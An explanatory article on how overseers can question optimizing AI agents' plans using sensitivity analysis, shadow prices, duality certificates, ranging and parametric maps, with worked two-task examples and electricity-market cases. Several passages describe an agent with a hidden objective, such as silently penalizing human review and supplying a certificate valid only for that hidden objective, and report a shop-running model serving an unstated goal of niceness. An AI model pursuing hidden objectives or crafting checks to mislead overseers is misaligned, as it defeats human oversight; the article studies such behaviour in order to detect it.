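# Explaining the choices of planning and optimizing AI agents through sensitivity analysis

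## What can an overseer ask about a plan that an optimizing agent chose?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the result of a calculation depends on its inputs. In an optimization problem, the result is a plan, and an overseer can ask how the best plan and its score would change if a limit were looser or tighter, or if one outcome counted for more. Analysts commonly use sensitivity analysis to check how far they can trust a plan when their data are rough. It also explains a plan by showing which limits are part of the reason for it, namely those that would lead to a different plan if they changed.

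An optimizing agent chooses the plan that scores best among those its constraints allow. The rule that gives each plan its score is the agent's objective. A constraint is a condition every plan must meet, such as a budget or a minimum number of doctors on a ward, and a plan that meets them all is feasible. The overseer is the person or body that must judge whether the agent chose its plan for acceptable reasons. Overseers usually have some account of what the agent is supposed to pursue, called its stated objective. They may also have to look for a hidden objective, which is anything the agent's choices serve that is not in the stated objective, whether or not the agent intends to conceal it.

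Staff scheduling fits the definition. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) describes software that assigns hospital physicians to duties and shifts, typically a month at a time. It treats the roster as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some decisions must be whole numbers, here a yes or no for each doctor and duty. Mandatory rest times and minimum staffing must always be met. Other conditions can be broken for a penalty. For example, the department sets a penalty for staffing a ward below the desired level, and the solver, the program that searches for the best roster, balances such penalties against fairness and the doctors' wishes. One cardiology department uses the system every day.

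Other systems fit this description more loosely. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and in reinforcement learning a computer adjusts the policy toward actions that have brought more reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how Facebook used such a policy to decide whether to send or drop a notification. The engineers defined the reward as a weighted sum of business metrics, which users' activity and interactions raised and each notification sent lowered. From logged data, the system learned to estimate the long-run reward of sending and of dropping, and it became more likely to send as the estimated advantage of sending grew. The engineers chose the reward but did not write the resulting policy themselves.

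Language models can take the role too. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, managing the inventory and setting prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which gave the model an objective and constraints in ordinary English. They told it to generate profits, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and capped stock at about 30 of each product. The shop lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes to the staff at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, after the company put another AI agent in charge as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful had led the models to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, their choices served a goal that the instructions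 did not mention.

### A plan with two tasks

Consider an agent with 100 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI software) and 80 hours of human review to divide between two tasks. A unit of task A earns 40 points and takes 2 GPU-hours and 1 review hour. A unit of task B earns 30 points and takes 1 GPU-hour and 2 review hours. Writing *a* and *b* for the units of each, the agent's problem is to

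maximize 40*a* + 30*b*

subject to

2*a* + *b* ≤ 100 (GPU-hours)

*a* + 2*b* ≤ 80 (review hours)

*a* ≥ 0, *b* ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear. The tenth unit of A earns and costs the same as the first, and fractions of a unit are possible.

Task B earns more points per GPU-hour (30 against 20), while task A earns more per review hour (40 against 15). An overseer who considered only computing time would expect the agent to do only B, and one who considered only reviewers' time would expect it to do only A.

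On a graph of *a* against *b*, the feasible plans fill a four-sided figure, and one can find the best plan by comparing only the corners. The score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so from any point inside the figure one can move to an edge, and then along that edge to a corner, without lowering the score.

| Units of A | Units of B | GPU-hours used | Review hours used | Points |
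|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 2,200 |

The agent should do 40 units of A and 20 of B. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026), which describes a software library for questioning solved optimization models, uses the same numbers and reports the same optimum for a factory that makes chairs and tables from labor and material.

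A binding constraint is a limit that the chosen plan uses up completely, and slack is the unused part of a limit. Both constraints bind in the best plan. Doing only A would leave 30 review hours of slack, and doing only B would leave 60 GPU-hours.

The agent keeps its plan because trading A for B, or B for A, would lose points, and in each case a particular scarce resource is the reason. Giving up one unit of A would free 2 GPU-hours and 1 review hour, but the review hour is enough for only half a unit of B, so the agent would lose 40 points and gain 15. The single GPU-hour freed by giving up one unit of B is enough for only half a unit of A, so the agent would lose 30 points and gain 20.

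### What counts as an answer to "why"

The last paragraph explained the plan without describing how a computer finds it. The simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed plans as long as the score rises. Starting from no work at all, it may reach the best plan through 50 units of A or through 40 units of B, depending on which task it adds first. Interior-point methods go through the middle of the region instead. Since every route ends at 40 units of A and 20 of B, the route can hardly be the reason for the plan. "Why" here therefore refers to how the choice depends on limits and trade-offs, not to the steps of the computation.

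Researchers who work on explaining automated planners mostly distinguish explaining how the algorithm works from explaining the plan in terms of the problem it solves. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argue that people generally don't need the algorithm's steps retold in plain language, and that "because it got me closer to the goal" doesn't help either, because the questioner already knew that. Their example is linear programming, which everyone in the field understands but whose results are still hard to explain without appealing to authority. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, separate algorithm-based explanations, which help people who build and debug planners, from model-based ones, which refer only to the problem and suit people affected by the plan. *Explainable Planning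 for Hybrid Systems* (2026) keeps that division and classes most of the field's work as model-based.

Some evidence suggests that users want this kind of answer. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports a study in which people put their own questions to a planning system. Of these questions, 89.9% were contrastive, asking why the planner had done one thing rather than another. Only 11 were about what the planner's parts did or how it worked.

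Limits and trade-offs explain the choice only if the plan is the best one, or close to it. When a solver runs out of time and returns the best plan it has found so far, or a learned policy misjudges a situation, the overseer also needs to know how the agent computed the plan.

### The questions and the analyses that answer them

| Question | Put to the example | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Why this plan? | What keeps the agent at 40 of A and 20 of B? | The binding constraints, each with its dual variable, a number that usually gives the gain from one more unit of the limit |
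| Why not another plan? | Why not at least as much B as A? | Contrastive explanation: impose the alternative, solve again, compare |
| What if a limit changed? | What would 10 more review hours bring? | Dual variables for small changes; for large ones a new solution, or parametric programming, which solves for a whole range of values at once |
| What would change the choice? | How much would B have to earn before the agent did only B? | The range over which the plan stays best; counterfactual explanation, which looks for a smallest change that makes a different plan optimal |
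| What is the agent really pursuing? | Does anything count besides points? | Inverse optimization, which looks for objectives that would make the observed choices optimal |

Some of these questions, such as the second, are simple to answer. Adding the condition that *b* be at least as large as *a* and solving again gives a best plan of 26⅔ units of each, worth about 1,867 points. The overseer's preference for balance would lower the plan's value by about 333 points, and the overseer can decide whether balance is worth that loss.

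Most of the list matches what practitioners ask. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) collected practitioners' queries and sorted them into five types for *OptiChat*, a dialogue system that answers plain-language questions about optimization models. Two types cover looking up data and repairing a model that has no feasible plan. The other three are sensitivity, what-if and why-not queries, which the system handles much as in the table. In one example, a user asks why the plan includes neither a steam boiler nor a furnace. The system adds a constraint requiring at least one of the two, solves the model again, and finds that the cost would rise from $0.673 million to $1.329 million. The tool in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), which draws up degree plans aimed at a desired job, likewise turns a user's query into extra constraints. In *Exploring Plan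 Space through Conversation* (2026), users can also ask *how* to get something the plan leaves out, and the answer lists the goals they would have to give up for it.

Fellahi orders the questions by how far they depart from the problem as first written, starting with a report on the solved plan, then small changes to the data, then changes to the model itself. The last question in the table doesn't fit this order, because an overseer who suspects a hidden objective doubts that the agent is solving the written problem. It doesn't fit the schemes of Fox and colleagues or Chakraborti and colleagues either, since they take the planner's problem as given and ask what follows from it.

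Suppose the agent came back with 50 units of A and no B. The written problem doesn't explain this plan, which gives up 200 points and leaves 30 review hours unused. But an agent that silently subtracted 10 points for every hour of human review would choose it, because 50 units of A would then score 1,500 points and the 40-and-20 plan only 1,400. An agent with no aversion to review would also choose it if it valued a unit of A at 70 points. A simple mistake could produce the same plan. The overseer will care a great deal which explanation is right, but can't tell from the plan alone.

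### What the overseer can get at

How many of the questions an overseer can answer depends on access. In the best case, the overseer has the agent's written model, meaning the objective and constraints as the solver receives them. The overseer can then carry out every analysis in the table that starts from a known objective, without the agent's help. Hospital rostering systems can provide such a model, although it may still omit things that people care about. Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues (2025), in *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital*, spent about a year generating rosters for a ward every four weeks and revising the model after the head nurse pointed out what was unacceptable or unnatural in them. Some of the head nurses' requirements came to light only when a roster broke them, and the developers still consider their model incomplete. With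 such a model, an overseer can explain exactly why the solver chose a roster, and the reason may be that the model omits something the head nurse cares about.

With less access, the overseer can only rerun the agent on changed inputs, for example by cutting the review hours from 80 to 70 and seeing what plan it produces. Each run answers one what-if question directly, but the overseer learns nothing certain about inputs that nobody tried. The overseer also has to change one thing at a time to know which change made the difference. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management of its shop during the second phase, so when profits improved, it could not rule out that they had improved despite the new chief executive.

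The overseer with the least access sees only past choices. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) restates a known result that, in linear problems, a plan at a corner is optimal for a whole cone of objectives, and seeing the same decision again does not narrow the cone. Someone who watches the agent deliver 40 of A and 20 of B every week cannot tell whether a unit of A is worth 40 points or 50, because the plan would be the same. Choices made under different limits would give more information, but an observer cannot set the limits.

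These levels resemble, but don't exactly match, the white-, grey- and black-box access that auditors describe. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats access as the main thing that determines what an investigation can find. In its scheme, whoever holds a model's weights and training data, typically its owner, has white-box access. A company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, with logs and prompts but no weights. A regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access, with only inputs, outputs and visible behavior. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outside evaluators of the leading AI systems can often only send queries, and only at the developer's discretion. White-box access to a roster solver includes the written model, but a neural network's weights are a long list of numbers in which no objective or constraint is written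 out, so the owner of a trained policy still has to rerun it to learn about its trade-offs.

Some systems belong to more than one level. According to Rawat, the ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers to passengers every two seconds with a conventional solver that maximizes a sum of scores. One term in each score is a learned estimate of what the driver can expect to earn later in the day, starting from the trip's destination. An overseer with the scores could solve the matching again and explain exactly why one driver got a trip and another did not, up to the point where the explanation depends on that estimate.

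## What do shadow prices say about why a plan was chosen?

Comparing four corners was enough to show that 40 units of A and 20 of B is the best plan, but checking every corner is impractical for a large problem. If an agent had 50 tasks, and the only limits were a separate cap on each, the feasible plans would have 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. Duality theory gives a shorter proof by assigning a shadow price to each limit. With the right prices, a few lines of arithmetic prove that no feasible plan scores higher. The prices also help explain the plan.

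### Putting a price on each resource

Suppose that someone sets a price, in points, on each of the agent's resources: *y* points for a GPU-hour and *z* points for an hour of review. Neither price may be negative. A unit of task A takes 2 GPU-hours and 1 review hour, so its resource bill is 2*y* + *z*. A unit of B has a bill of *y* + 2*z*. Now require each task's bill to be at least as large as the points the task earns:

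2*y* + *z* ≥ 40 (task A)

*y* + 2*z* ≥ 30 (task B)

At such prices, no plan can earn more points than its resources cost. And because the agent has only 100 GPU-hours and 80 review hours, no plan's resources can cost more than 100*y* + 80*z*. For a plan with *a* units of A and *b* units of B,

40*a* + 30*b* ≤ (2*y* + *z*)*a* + (*y* + 2*z*)*b* = *y*(2*a* + *b*) + *z*(*a* + 2*b*) ≤ 100*y* + 80*z*.

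The first inequality holds because each task's bill is at least as large as its points, and the last holds because the plan stays within its resource limits. The equation between them adds up the same total by resource instead of by task. By this argument, known as weak duality, any prices that produce such bills cap the score of every feasible plan, including plans nobody has thought of.

| Points per GPU-hour | Points per review hour | Bill for A | Bill for B | Cap on every plan's score |
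|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 2,800 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 30 | 2,400 |
| 15 | 10 | 40 | 35 | 2,300 |
| 16⅔ | 6⅔ | 40 | 30 | 2,200 |

Finding the lowest cap is also a linear program, called the dual of the agent's problem. Weak duality guarantees only that the lowest cap is at least as high as the best score. By strong duality, the two are equal whenever the linear program has a best plan. Iancu (2025) proves this geometrically in *Linear Optimization Duality* and also points out a connection with the simplex method that makes the result easier to see.

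At each corner, we can look for prices at which every task in use breaks even and every resource with slack has a price of zero. With 50 units of A and no B, 30 review hours are idle, so their price is zero and A breaks even at 20 points per GPU-hour. At these prices, a unit of B uses resources worth 20 points and earns 30, so B is worth adding. With 40 units of B and no A, GPU-hours have a price of zero and B breaks even at 15 points per review hour. A unit of A then uses resources worth 15 points and earns 40, so A is worth adding. The corner with 40 units of A and 20 of B is the only one where neither task earns more than the value of the resources it uses. The break-even prices there are 16⅔ points per GPU-hour and 6⅔ per review hour. At every corner, the break-even prices value the agent's whole supply at the plan's score, so when no task earns more than its resources are worth, the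 cap equals the score and the simplex method stops.

### A proof that the overseer can check

The overseer can use the shadow prices as a certificate that the plan is optimal. At 16.67 points per GPU-hour and 6.67 per review hour, the agent's resources are worth 100 × 16.67 + 80 × 6.67 = 2,200 points (using unrounded prices). No feasible plan can score more than this total, and the agent's plan reaches it.

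To check the certificate, the overseer confirms that the plan keeps within its limits, that no price is negative, that each task's bill covers its points, and that the two totals agree. The overseer doesn't need to trust the solver. The agent could supply the prices itself, even by guessing, because a bad plan fails the check whatever the prices are. Either some task's bill is less than its points, which the overseer will notice, or the prices give a true cap, which a plan worth 2,000 points cannot reach. The check also takes little work compared with finding the plan. It needs at most one multiplication for each combination of task and resource, plus the totals.

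Approximate prices can still show how close a plan is to the best one. If the overseer uses the rounded prices of 16.67 and 6.67, the bills come to 40.01 and 30.01 and the cap to 2,200.60, so the plan must be within 0.6 points of the best. Iancu notes that the same comparison shows the most that could still be gained when a solver has not finished. Someone who had only the prices of 20 and 5 could say that the 40-and-20 plan was at most 200 points short.

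### What one more hour is worth

So far the prices have only been part of a proof. *Duality in Linear Programming* (McCarl and Spreen, 2020) interprets dual variables as the marginal values of the resources, which is why people usually call them shadow prices. With 101 GPU-hours instead of 100, the best plan is 40⅔ units of A and 19⅔ of B. The agent does two-thirds of a unit more of A, worth 26.67 points, and gives up a third of a unit of B, worth 10, to free the review time. The net gain is 16.67 points. With an extra review hour instead, the agent does two-thirds of a unit more of B and a third of a unit less of A, for a net gain of 6.67 points.

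The shadow price of a GPU-hour would be hard to guess from simpler figures. The plan earns an average of 22 points per GPU-hour, with task A earning 20 and task B earning 30. One more hour adds only 16.67 points, because the agent must rearrange the rest of its work to use it. Fellahi checks the other shadow price, that of material in the factory version of the problem, by solving it again with 20 fewer units. Profit falls by 133.33, which is 20 times the shadow price.

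A shadow price may itself need explaining. *How to Analyze the Results of Linear Programs* describes path tracing, which looks for the part of the model whose activity costs account for the price. In the two-task problem, the trade between A and B accounts for the price. For most overseers, "another GPU-hour would let the agent swap a third of a unit of B for two-thirds of a unit of A" will be a better explanation than "16.67".

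### Why the agent leaves a task out

The agent now has a third option, task C. Each unit earns 20 points and takes 1 GPU-hour and 1 review hour. The best plan contains no C, even though C earns as much per GPU-hour as A does and more per review hour than B does (20 points against 15).

At the shadow prices, the resources needed for one unit of C are worth 16.67 + 6.67 = 23.33 points, but the unit adds only 20 points to the score. The difference of 3.33 is C's reduced cost. The same resources, 1 GPU-hour and 1 review hour, would produce 23.33 points if the agent used them for a third of a unit of A and a third of a unit of B. C is therefore worse than a mixture of A and B, although an overseer who compared it with each of them on one resource at a time would not find it worse than both. The agent will leave C out until a unit is worth at least 23.33 points. If the overseer required one unit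 of C anyway, the best score would drop by the reduced cost, to 2,196.67.

Solvers generally report reduced costs along with the plan. LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions*, a textbook chapter on the software company's site, describes a factory that makes no video recorders. Their reduced cost is $3, meaning that the resources needed to make one recorder would earn $3 more in the factory's other products than the recorder would.

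### Where a worse plan loses its points

Shadow prices can also explain why a plan falls short of the best one. The plan of 50 units of A and no B scores 200 points below the best plan. It leaves 30 review hours unused, and at a shadow price of 6.67 points per hour, those hours account for the whole loss.

This works for any feasible plan. In the chain of inequalities that proved weak duality, a plan can lose points in only two places. It loses the reduced cost of each unit of a task whose bill exceeds its points, and it loses the price of each hour that it leaves unused. If *y* is the shadow price of a resource and *s* its slack, and *r* is the reduced cost of a task and *x* the number of units done, then

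best score − plan's score = sum of *y* × *s* over all resources + sum of *r* × *x* over all tasks.

The shortfall is priced slack plus the reduced costs of the options used.

| Plan | Points | Shortfall | From idle GPU-hours | From idle review hours | From doing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 A | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 40 B | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 A, 10 B, 30 C | 2,100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
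| 30 A, 30 C | 1,800 | 400 | 166.67 | 133.33 | 100 |

The plan in the third row would pass a check for waste because it uses every hour of both resources, but some of those hours go to a task that yields fewer points than the hours are worth at their shadow prices. The identity also explains why the balanced plan that the overseer asked about earlier, with 26⅔ units of each task, loses about 333 points. It leaves 20 GPU-hours idle, each worth 16.67 points.

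The agent could not have earned the 200 points just by putting the idle reviewers to work, because every GPU-hour was taken and they had nothing to review. To use their 30 hours, the agent would have had to drop 10 units of A, losing 400 points, and do 20 units of B, gaining 600. The split shows which idle resource accounts for the loss, but recovering the points may require changing the whole plan.

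The best plan has a shortfall of zero, and no term in the identity can be negative, so every term must be zero for that plan. A resource with slack must therefore have a price of zero, and a task in use must have a reduced cost of zero. This rule is called complementary slackness, and Iancu proves it in this way. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) puts it in business terms: at the shadow prices, every active process breaks even, and no inactive one would make a profit. These prices come from the optimization, not from a market, and the paper identifies them with the "objectively determined valuations" of Leonid Kantorovich, a founder of linear programming.

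### Charging for resources instead of limiting them

Another way to use the prices is to drop the limits and charge the agent for the hours it uses beyond them, with a credit for any it leaves unused. Its score is then

*L* = 40*a* + 30*b* + *y*(100 − 2*a* − *b*) + *z*(80 − *a* − 2*b*).

This expression is the Lagrangian. *Duality in Optimization* (Bariya, 2026) describes it as a game in which one player chooses the plan and the other sets the prices. If the price-setter moves first and wants to keep the agent's score down, it must charge at least as much for each task as the task is worth, because otherwise the agent would repeat an underpriced task endlessly. The lowest score it can hold the agent to is 2,200, which it achieves by setting the shadow prices. If the agent moves first, it must respect the limits, because the price-setter could charge any amount for exceeding them. The highest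 score the agent can guarantee is also 2,200.

At the shadow prices, A and B are each worth exactly as much as the resources they use, so the Lagrangian equals 2,200 for every combination of them, even one that would take a thousand GPU-hours. The prices therefore explain why no exchange between A and B improves the plan, but they don't explain why the agent does 40 of one and 20 of the other, since those quantities come from the limits.

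The general conditions for a best plan are called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, lists four: the plan keeps within its limits, no price on an upper limit is negative, complementary slackness holds, and the slope of the Lagrangian with respect to the plan is zero, so that at those prices no small change in the plan would help. The requirement that amounts can't be negative also counts as a limit, and its price is the reduced cost. In a linear program, a plan is optimal exactly when there are prices that meet all four conditions. This also holds for convex problems, a wider class that allows for diminishing returns, as long as some plan meets the limits with room to spare. With yes-or-no decisions, as in a hospital roster, even the lowest cap may be above the best score, and then no prices can certify the plan.

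### Published prices in electricity markets

Electricity markets use shadow prices every day to explain an optimizer's decisions. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market in a large part of the eastern United States. Its software sets each power plant's output to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the transmission lines. The model has a constraint for each location on the grid that requires supply and demand there to balance. The dual variable of that constraint is the locational marginal price, the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at that location.

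Suppose a grid has a western plant that generates power at $20 per megawatt-hour and an eastern plant that generates it at $50. The line between them can carry 100 megawatts. If the east needs 150 megawatts, the line is full and the eastern plant must supply the remaining 50. One more megawatt of capacity on the line would replace a $50 megawatt-hour with a $20 one every hour, so the line's shadow price is $30.

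Complementary slackness explains each plant's output. *Shadow Pricing in Transient Stability-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2026) shows that the local price differs from a generator's marginal cost only because of the generator's output limits. A plant runs at full output if the price is above its marginal cost and at its minimum if the price is below. An owner who asks why a plant is running at half its capacity can learn that its marginal cost equals the local price.

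PJM also splits each location's price into a system energy component, a congestion component and a component for power lost in transmission, according to its *Formation of Locational Marginal Pricing and the System Energy Component of LMP* (2023). The congestion component comes from the shadow prices of the full lines. Monitoring Analytics' *Constraint Based Congestion Calculations* (2020) gives each line's contribution as its shadow price times a distribution factor, which reflects how much power drawn at that location affects the flow on the line. PJM's *Markets & Operations* page offers files listing the day-ahead market's binding constraints and their shadow prices, so outsiders can look up which lines contributed to a high price.

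Monitoring Analytics points out, however, that the division between energy and congestion is arbitrary and depends on which location serves as the reference. If the reference is the west of the invented grid, the eastern price of $50 consists of $20 for energy and $30 for congestion. If the reference is the east, the eastern price is all energy, and the western price of $20 becomes $50 for energy minus $30 for congestion. The total prices and the shadow price of the line are the same either way. *Impact of Wind-Solar-Battery Growth on Electricity Prices* (2026), which adds a component for scarce reserves to its split, calls the result "an accounting identity under these definitions". An overseer given such a breakdown should ask which parts would stay the same if the reference location changed.

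The overseer also has to check that the prices come from the same problem that produced the plan. In PJM, this has not been quite true since September 2021. Monitoring Analytics (2025) explains that the official prices now come from a separate pricing run that relaxes the output limits of certain quick-starting plants, and that they no longer equal the short-run marginal cost of power.

### What the prices take for granted

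A shadow price is marginal, so it can be a poor guide to a large change. If the limit rises from 100 to 200 GPU-hours, multiplying the price of 16.67 by the extra 100 hours predicts a gain of 1,667 points, but the true gain is 1,000 because the agent runs out of review time first. The gain from loosening a limit can never exceed the price times the change, because each task's resource use, valued at the old prices, is still worth at least the points the task earns. The overseer has to calculate separately how far a limit can move before the price stops being exact.

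Prices also take the rest of the model as given. In *Impact of Wind-Solar-Battery Growth on Electricity Prices*, the simulated prices depend on earlier decisions about which plants to switch on, so they can't explain those decisions on their own. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a simulated power market for training AI agents, shows that a plant the system switches on can therefore lose money at the resulting prices, because its revenue may not cover its startup cost.

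The same goes for the objective. In that simulator, as in real markets, the software minimizes the cost of the plants' offers, not their true costs. If the eastern plant in the invented grid offered its power at $70 instead of $50, the eastern price would be $70 and the shadow price of the line $50, and the certificate would still be correct. Checking whether the offer was honest requires information from outside the model. In PJM, the independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, compares offers with costs. Its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives an average real-time price for 2025 of $50.73 per megawatt-hour, of which gas accounted for $22.21. Offers above cost added $3.56 to the price, and offers below cost reduced it by $3.72.

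An AI agent with a hidden objective can also produce a certificate that is valid for that objective. The agent that silently subtracts 10 points for every review hour values a unit of A at 30 points and a unit of B at 10. For its plan of 50 units of A, it can present prices of 15 points per GPU-hour and zero per review hour. The resulting bills of 30 for A and 15 for B cover the agent's values, and the cap of 1,500 equals the plan's score under those values. The proof fails only when the overseer uses the stated values of 40 and 30, because A's bill of 30 is then less than its 40 points.

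## How much must change before the agent would choose a different plan?

A shadow price is valid only while the same limits keep binding, so an overseer who relies on one needs to know how far the limits can move. Ranging measures this by changing one number in the problem, keeping the others fixed, and finding the value at which the agent would choose differently.

Suppose the agent has *G* GPU-hours and *R* review hours and uses them all. Then 2*a* + *b* = *G* and *a* + 2*b* = *R*, and solving the two equations gives

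*a* = (2*G* − *R*)/3 and *b* = (2*R* − *G*)/3.

With 100 GPU-hours and 80 review hours, the formulas give the earlier plan of 40 and 20. They work until one of the amounts would become negative. If GPU-hours stay at 100, task B drops out of the plan when review hours fall to 50, and task A drops out when they rise to 200.

The points can also vary within a range without changing the plan. Giving up a unit of either task makes room for only half a unit of the other, so neither trade raises the total as long as a unit of A is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of B. With B at 30 points, A can be worth anything from 15 to 60.

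| Number | Now | Range | Below the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review hours | 80 | 50 to 200 | Only A | Only B |
| GPU-hours | 100 | 40 to 160 | Only B | Only A |
| Points for A | 40 | 15 to 60 | Only B | Only A |
| Points for B | 30 | 20 to 80 | Only A | Only B |

A limit can change within its range without removing either task from the plan or altering the shadow prices, but each hour added or removed changes the quantities. When a task's point value changes within its range, the quantities stay the same but the shadow prices change. If A were worth 50 points, for example, the agent would still do 40 and 20, but a GPU-hour would be worth 23.33 points instead of 16.67.

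A range also depends on the agent's other options. With task C available at 20 points, A's range shrinks to between 30 and 60, because below 30 the agent would start doing C. When a range is wide, an agent with a hidden objective could also choose the same plan. For example, an agent with a hidden penalty for human review would still choose 40 and 20 if the penalty were less than 6.67 points per review hour, the shadow price of that hour.

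### From no reviewers to too many

Ranging stops at the first change of plan, while parametric programming continues past it and solves the problem for every value of the number being varied. Here is what happens if the agent has 100 GPU-hours and the overseer raises the review hours from zero.

With up to 50 review hours, the agent does only A, completing one unit per review hour, and each hour adds 40 points. With 30 review hours, it would leave 40 GPU-hours idle. Review time is the only scarce resource, so the agent picks the task that earns the most points per review hour. If an overseer asked why the agent was doing no B, the explanation would be that review time is short and buying more GPUs would not help.

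Between 50 and 200 review hours, both limits bind, and each extra review hour adds 6.67 points, as it does at 80 hours. As review hours increase over this range, the agent replaces A with B until A falls from 50 units to none, even though A needs review too. It does this because B earns more per GPU-hour, and the extra review hours let it choose more of B. An overseer who noticed the fall might wrongly suspect the agent of avoiding A.

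Above 200 hours, the agent does 100 units of B, the score stays at 3,000, and any extra reviewer time goes unused. The overseer who looked only at reviewers' time and expected only A would have been right at the low end of the sweep, and the one who looked only at computing time would have been right at the high end.

A graph of the best score against review hours thus has three straight pieces, with slopes of 40, 6.67 and 0, and breaks at 50 and 200 hours. The graph is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, as is true whenever someone loosens a limit in a linear program that maximizes a score. To see why, take the best plans for 20 and 80 review hours, which earn 800 and 2,200 points. Combining half of each plan uses 50 review hours and earns 1,500 points, so the best score at 50 hours must be at least 1,500 (it is 2,000). If an agent reported scores that rose faster as the limit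 loosened, they could not all be the best scores of one linear program.

### Changing several numbers at once

Each range assumes that only one number changes. If two change at once, a different plan can become best even though each number stays within its range. For example, 50 points per unit of A and 24 per unit of B are each within their range, but together they make 50 units of A alone worth 2,500 points, while the plan of 40 units of A and 20 of B is worth only 2,480.

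Richard Wendell's tolerance approach handles this by finding one percentage by which all the chosen numbers can be wrong at once without changing the plan. *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis* (Wendell and Chen, 2010) gives a formula for this percentage when the chosen numbers are the objective's coefficients, which here are the points per unit. For the two tasks, the result is 20%. In the worst case within that limit, A is worth 48 points per unit and B only 24, and any further change in the same directions would make the agent drop B.

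However, Wendell and Chen point out that the tolerance is often close to zero in problems of moderate or large size, because some other plan is nearly as good. Adding task C to the example already cuts the tolerance from 20% to 7.7%. Better information raises the tolerance. In Wendell and Chen's own example, which has four activities, it rises from 8.47% to 17.24% if one of the four coefficients is known exactly.

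The review also covers a measure of how far the chosen plan could fall short of the best one when errors exceed the tolerance. If the points for A and B could each be off by 30%, the 40-and-20 plan would fall at most 100 points short. This measure is often more useful to an overseer than the tolerance, because even when a tiny error would make another plan better, the chosen plan may still be almost as good.

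The best score can be sensitive to errors in the data even when the choice of plan is not. Hladík (2023), in *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis*, calculates how fast the best score can worsen when all the data vary at once. His formula is simple when the optimal plan and its shadow prices are unique. By this formula, a 1% error in every number of the two-task problem could lower the best score by about 66 points, or 3%, though the agent would still do both tasks.

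### A map of the agent's decisions

If both limits can vary, the agent's whole decision rule fits in three rows.

| Review hours | Units of A | Units of B | What binds | Price of a GPU-hour | Price of a review hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than *G*/2 | *R* | 0 | Review hours | 0 | 40 |
| From *G*/2 to 2*G* | (2*G* − *R*)/3 | (2*R* − *G*)/3 | Both | 16.67 | 6.67 |
| More than 2*G* | 0 | *G* | GPU-hours | 30 | 0 |

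Each row describes a critical region, a set of parameter values over which the same constraints bind and one formula gives the plan. The same construction works for any linear program. When a set of binding constraints determines the plan, solving them as linear equations gives the plan as an affine function of the limits (a constant plus a multiple of each limit). The shadow prices don't depend on the limits as long as the same constraints bind, so a certificate of optimality for one point in the region holds throughout it. The formula fails only where it would make some amount negative or break another limit. Each of those conditions is a linear inequality, so the region has flat sides. Since there are only finitely many sets of constraints, finitely many regions cover every case.

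Tomas Gal and Josef Nedoma showed how to find all the regions in *Multiparametric Linear Programming* (1972). Their method treats the regions as nodes of a connected graph and searches the graph until it has found every node, so the regions cover the parameter space without overlapping. A similar method handles changes to the objective. In that case, the plan stays constant within each region while the shadow prices vary.

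Engineers use such maps in model predictive control. A model predictive controller uses a model of a system, such as a chemical plant, to plan the best sequence of control actions over a short horizon, and it normally solves a new optimization problem after each measurement. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) showed how to solve the problem in advance for all states of the system. The objective is quadratic instead of linear, but once the binding constraints are known, the conditions for the best plan are still linear equations. The resulting rule is continuous and consists of linear pieces. While running, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and evaluate that region's formula.

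The main aim was speed, but *The explicit solution of constrained LP-based receding horizon control* (Bemporad, 2000) also lists insight into what the controller does in different regions as an advantage. An overseer with the map can inspect the rule before the controller acts. For instance, the table above proves that the agent never does B alone unless it has at least twice as many review hours as GPU-hours. Re-running the agent a thousand times could support that claim but not prove it.

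How readable the map is depends on how the engineers set up the problem. *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming* (Lamakani and Pistikopoulos, 2026) computes maps for a controller of a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two substances. The controller adjusts a single setting over one minute, based on how far the top and bottom products are from their targets. When the problem treats time as continuous, the map has five regions, and one sentence can describe them all: the controller keeps the setting at its upper or lower limit throughout, starts at one of those limits and later leaves it, or never reaches a limit.

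Most such controllers divide time into steps. With ten steps, the map for the same column had 23 regions. In one of them, the controller holds the setting at its lower limit for nine steps and moves it off the limit for the tenth. The continuous map treats "lower limit, then free" as one region no matter when the setting leaves the limit, and that is surely the better explanation. But the overseer also needs the map of the controller that is running. From one starting point near a boundary, the continuous controller keeps the setting at its upper limit for 59.2 seconds, one ten-step version for 54 seconds, and another for the full minute.

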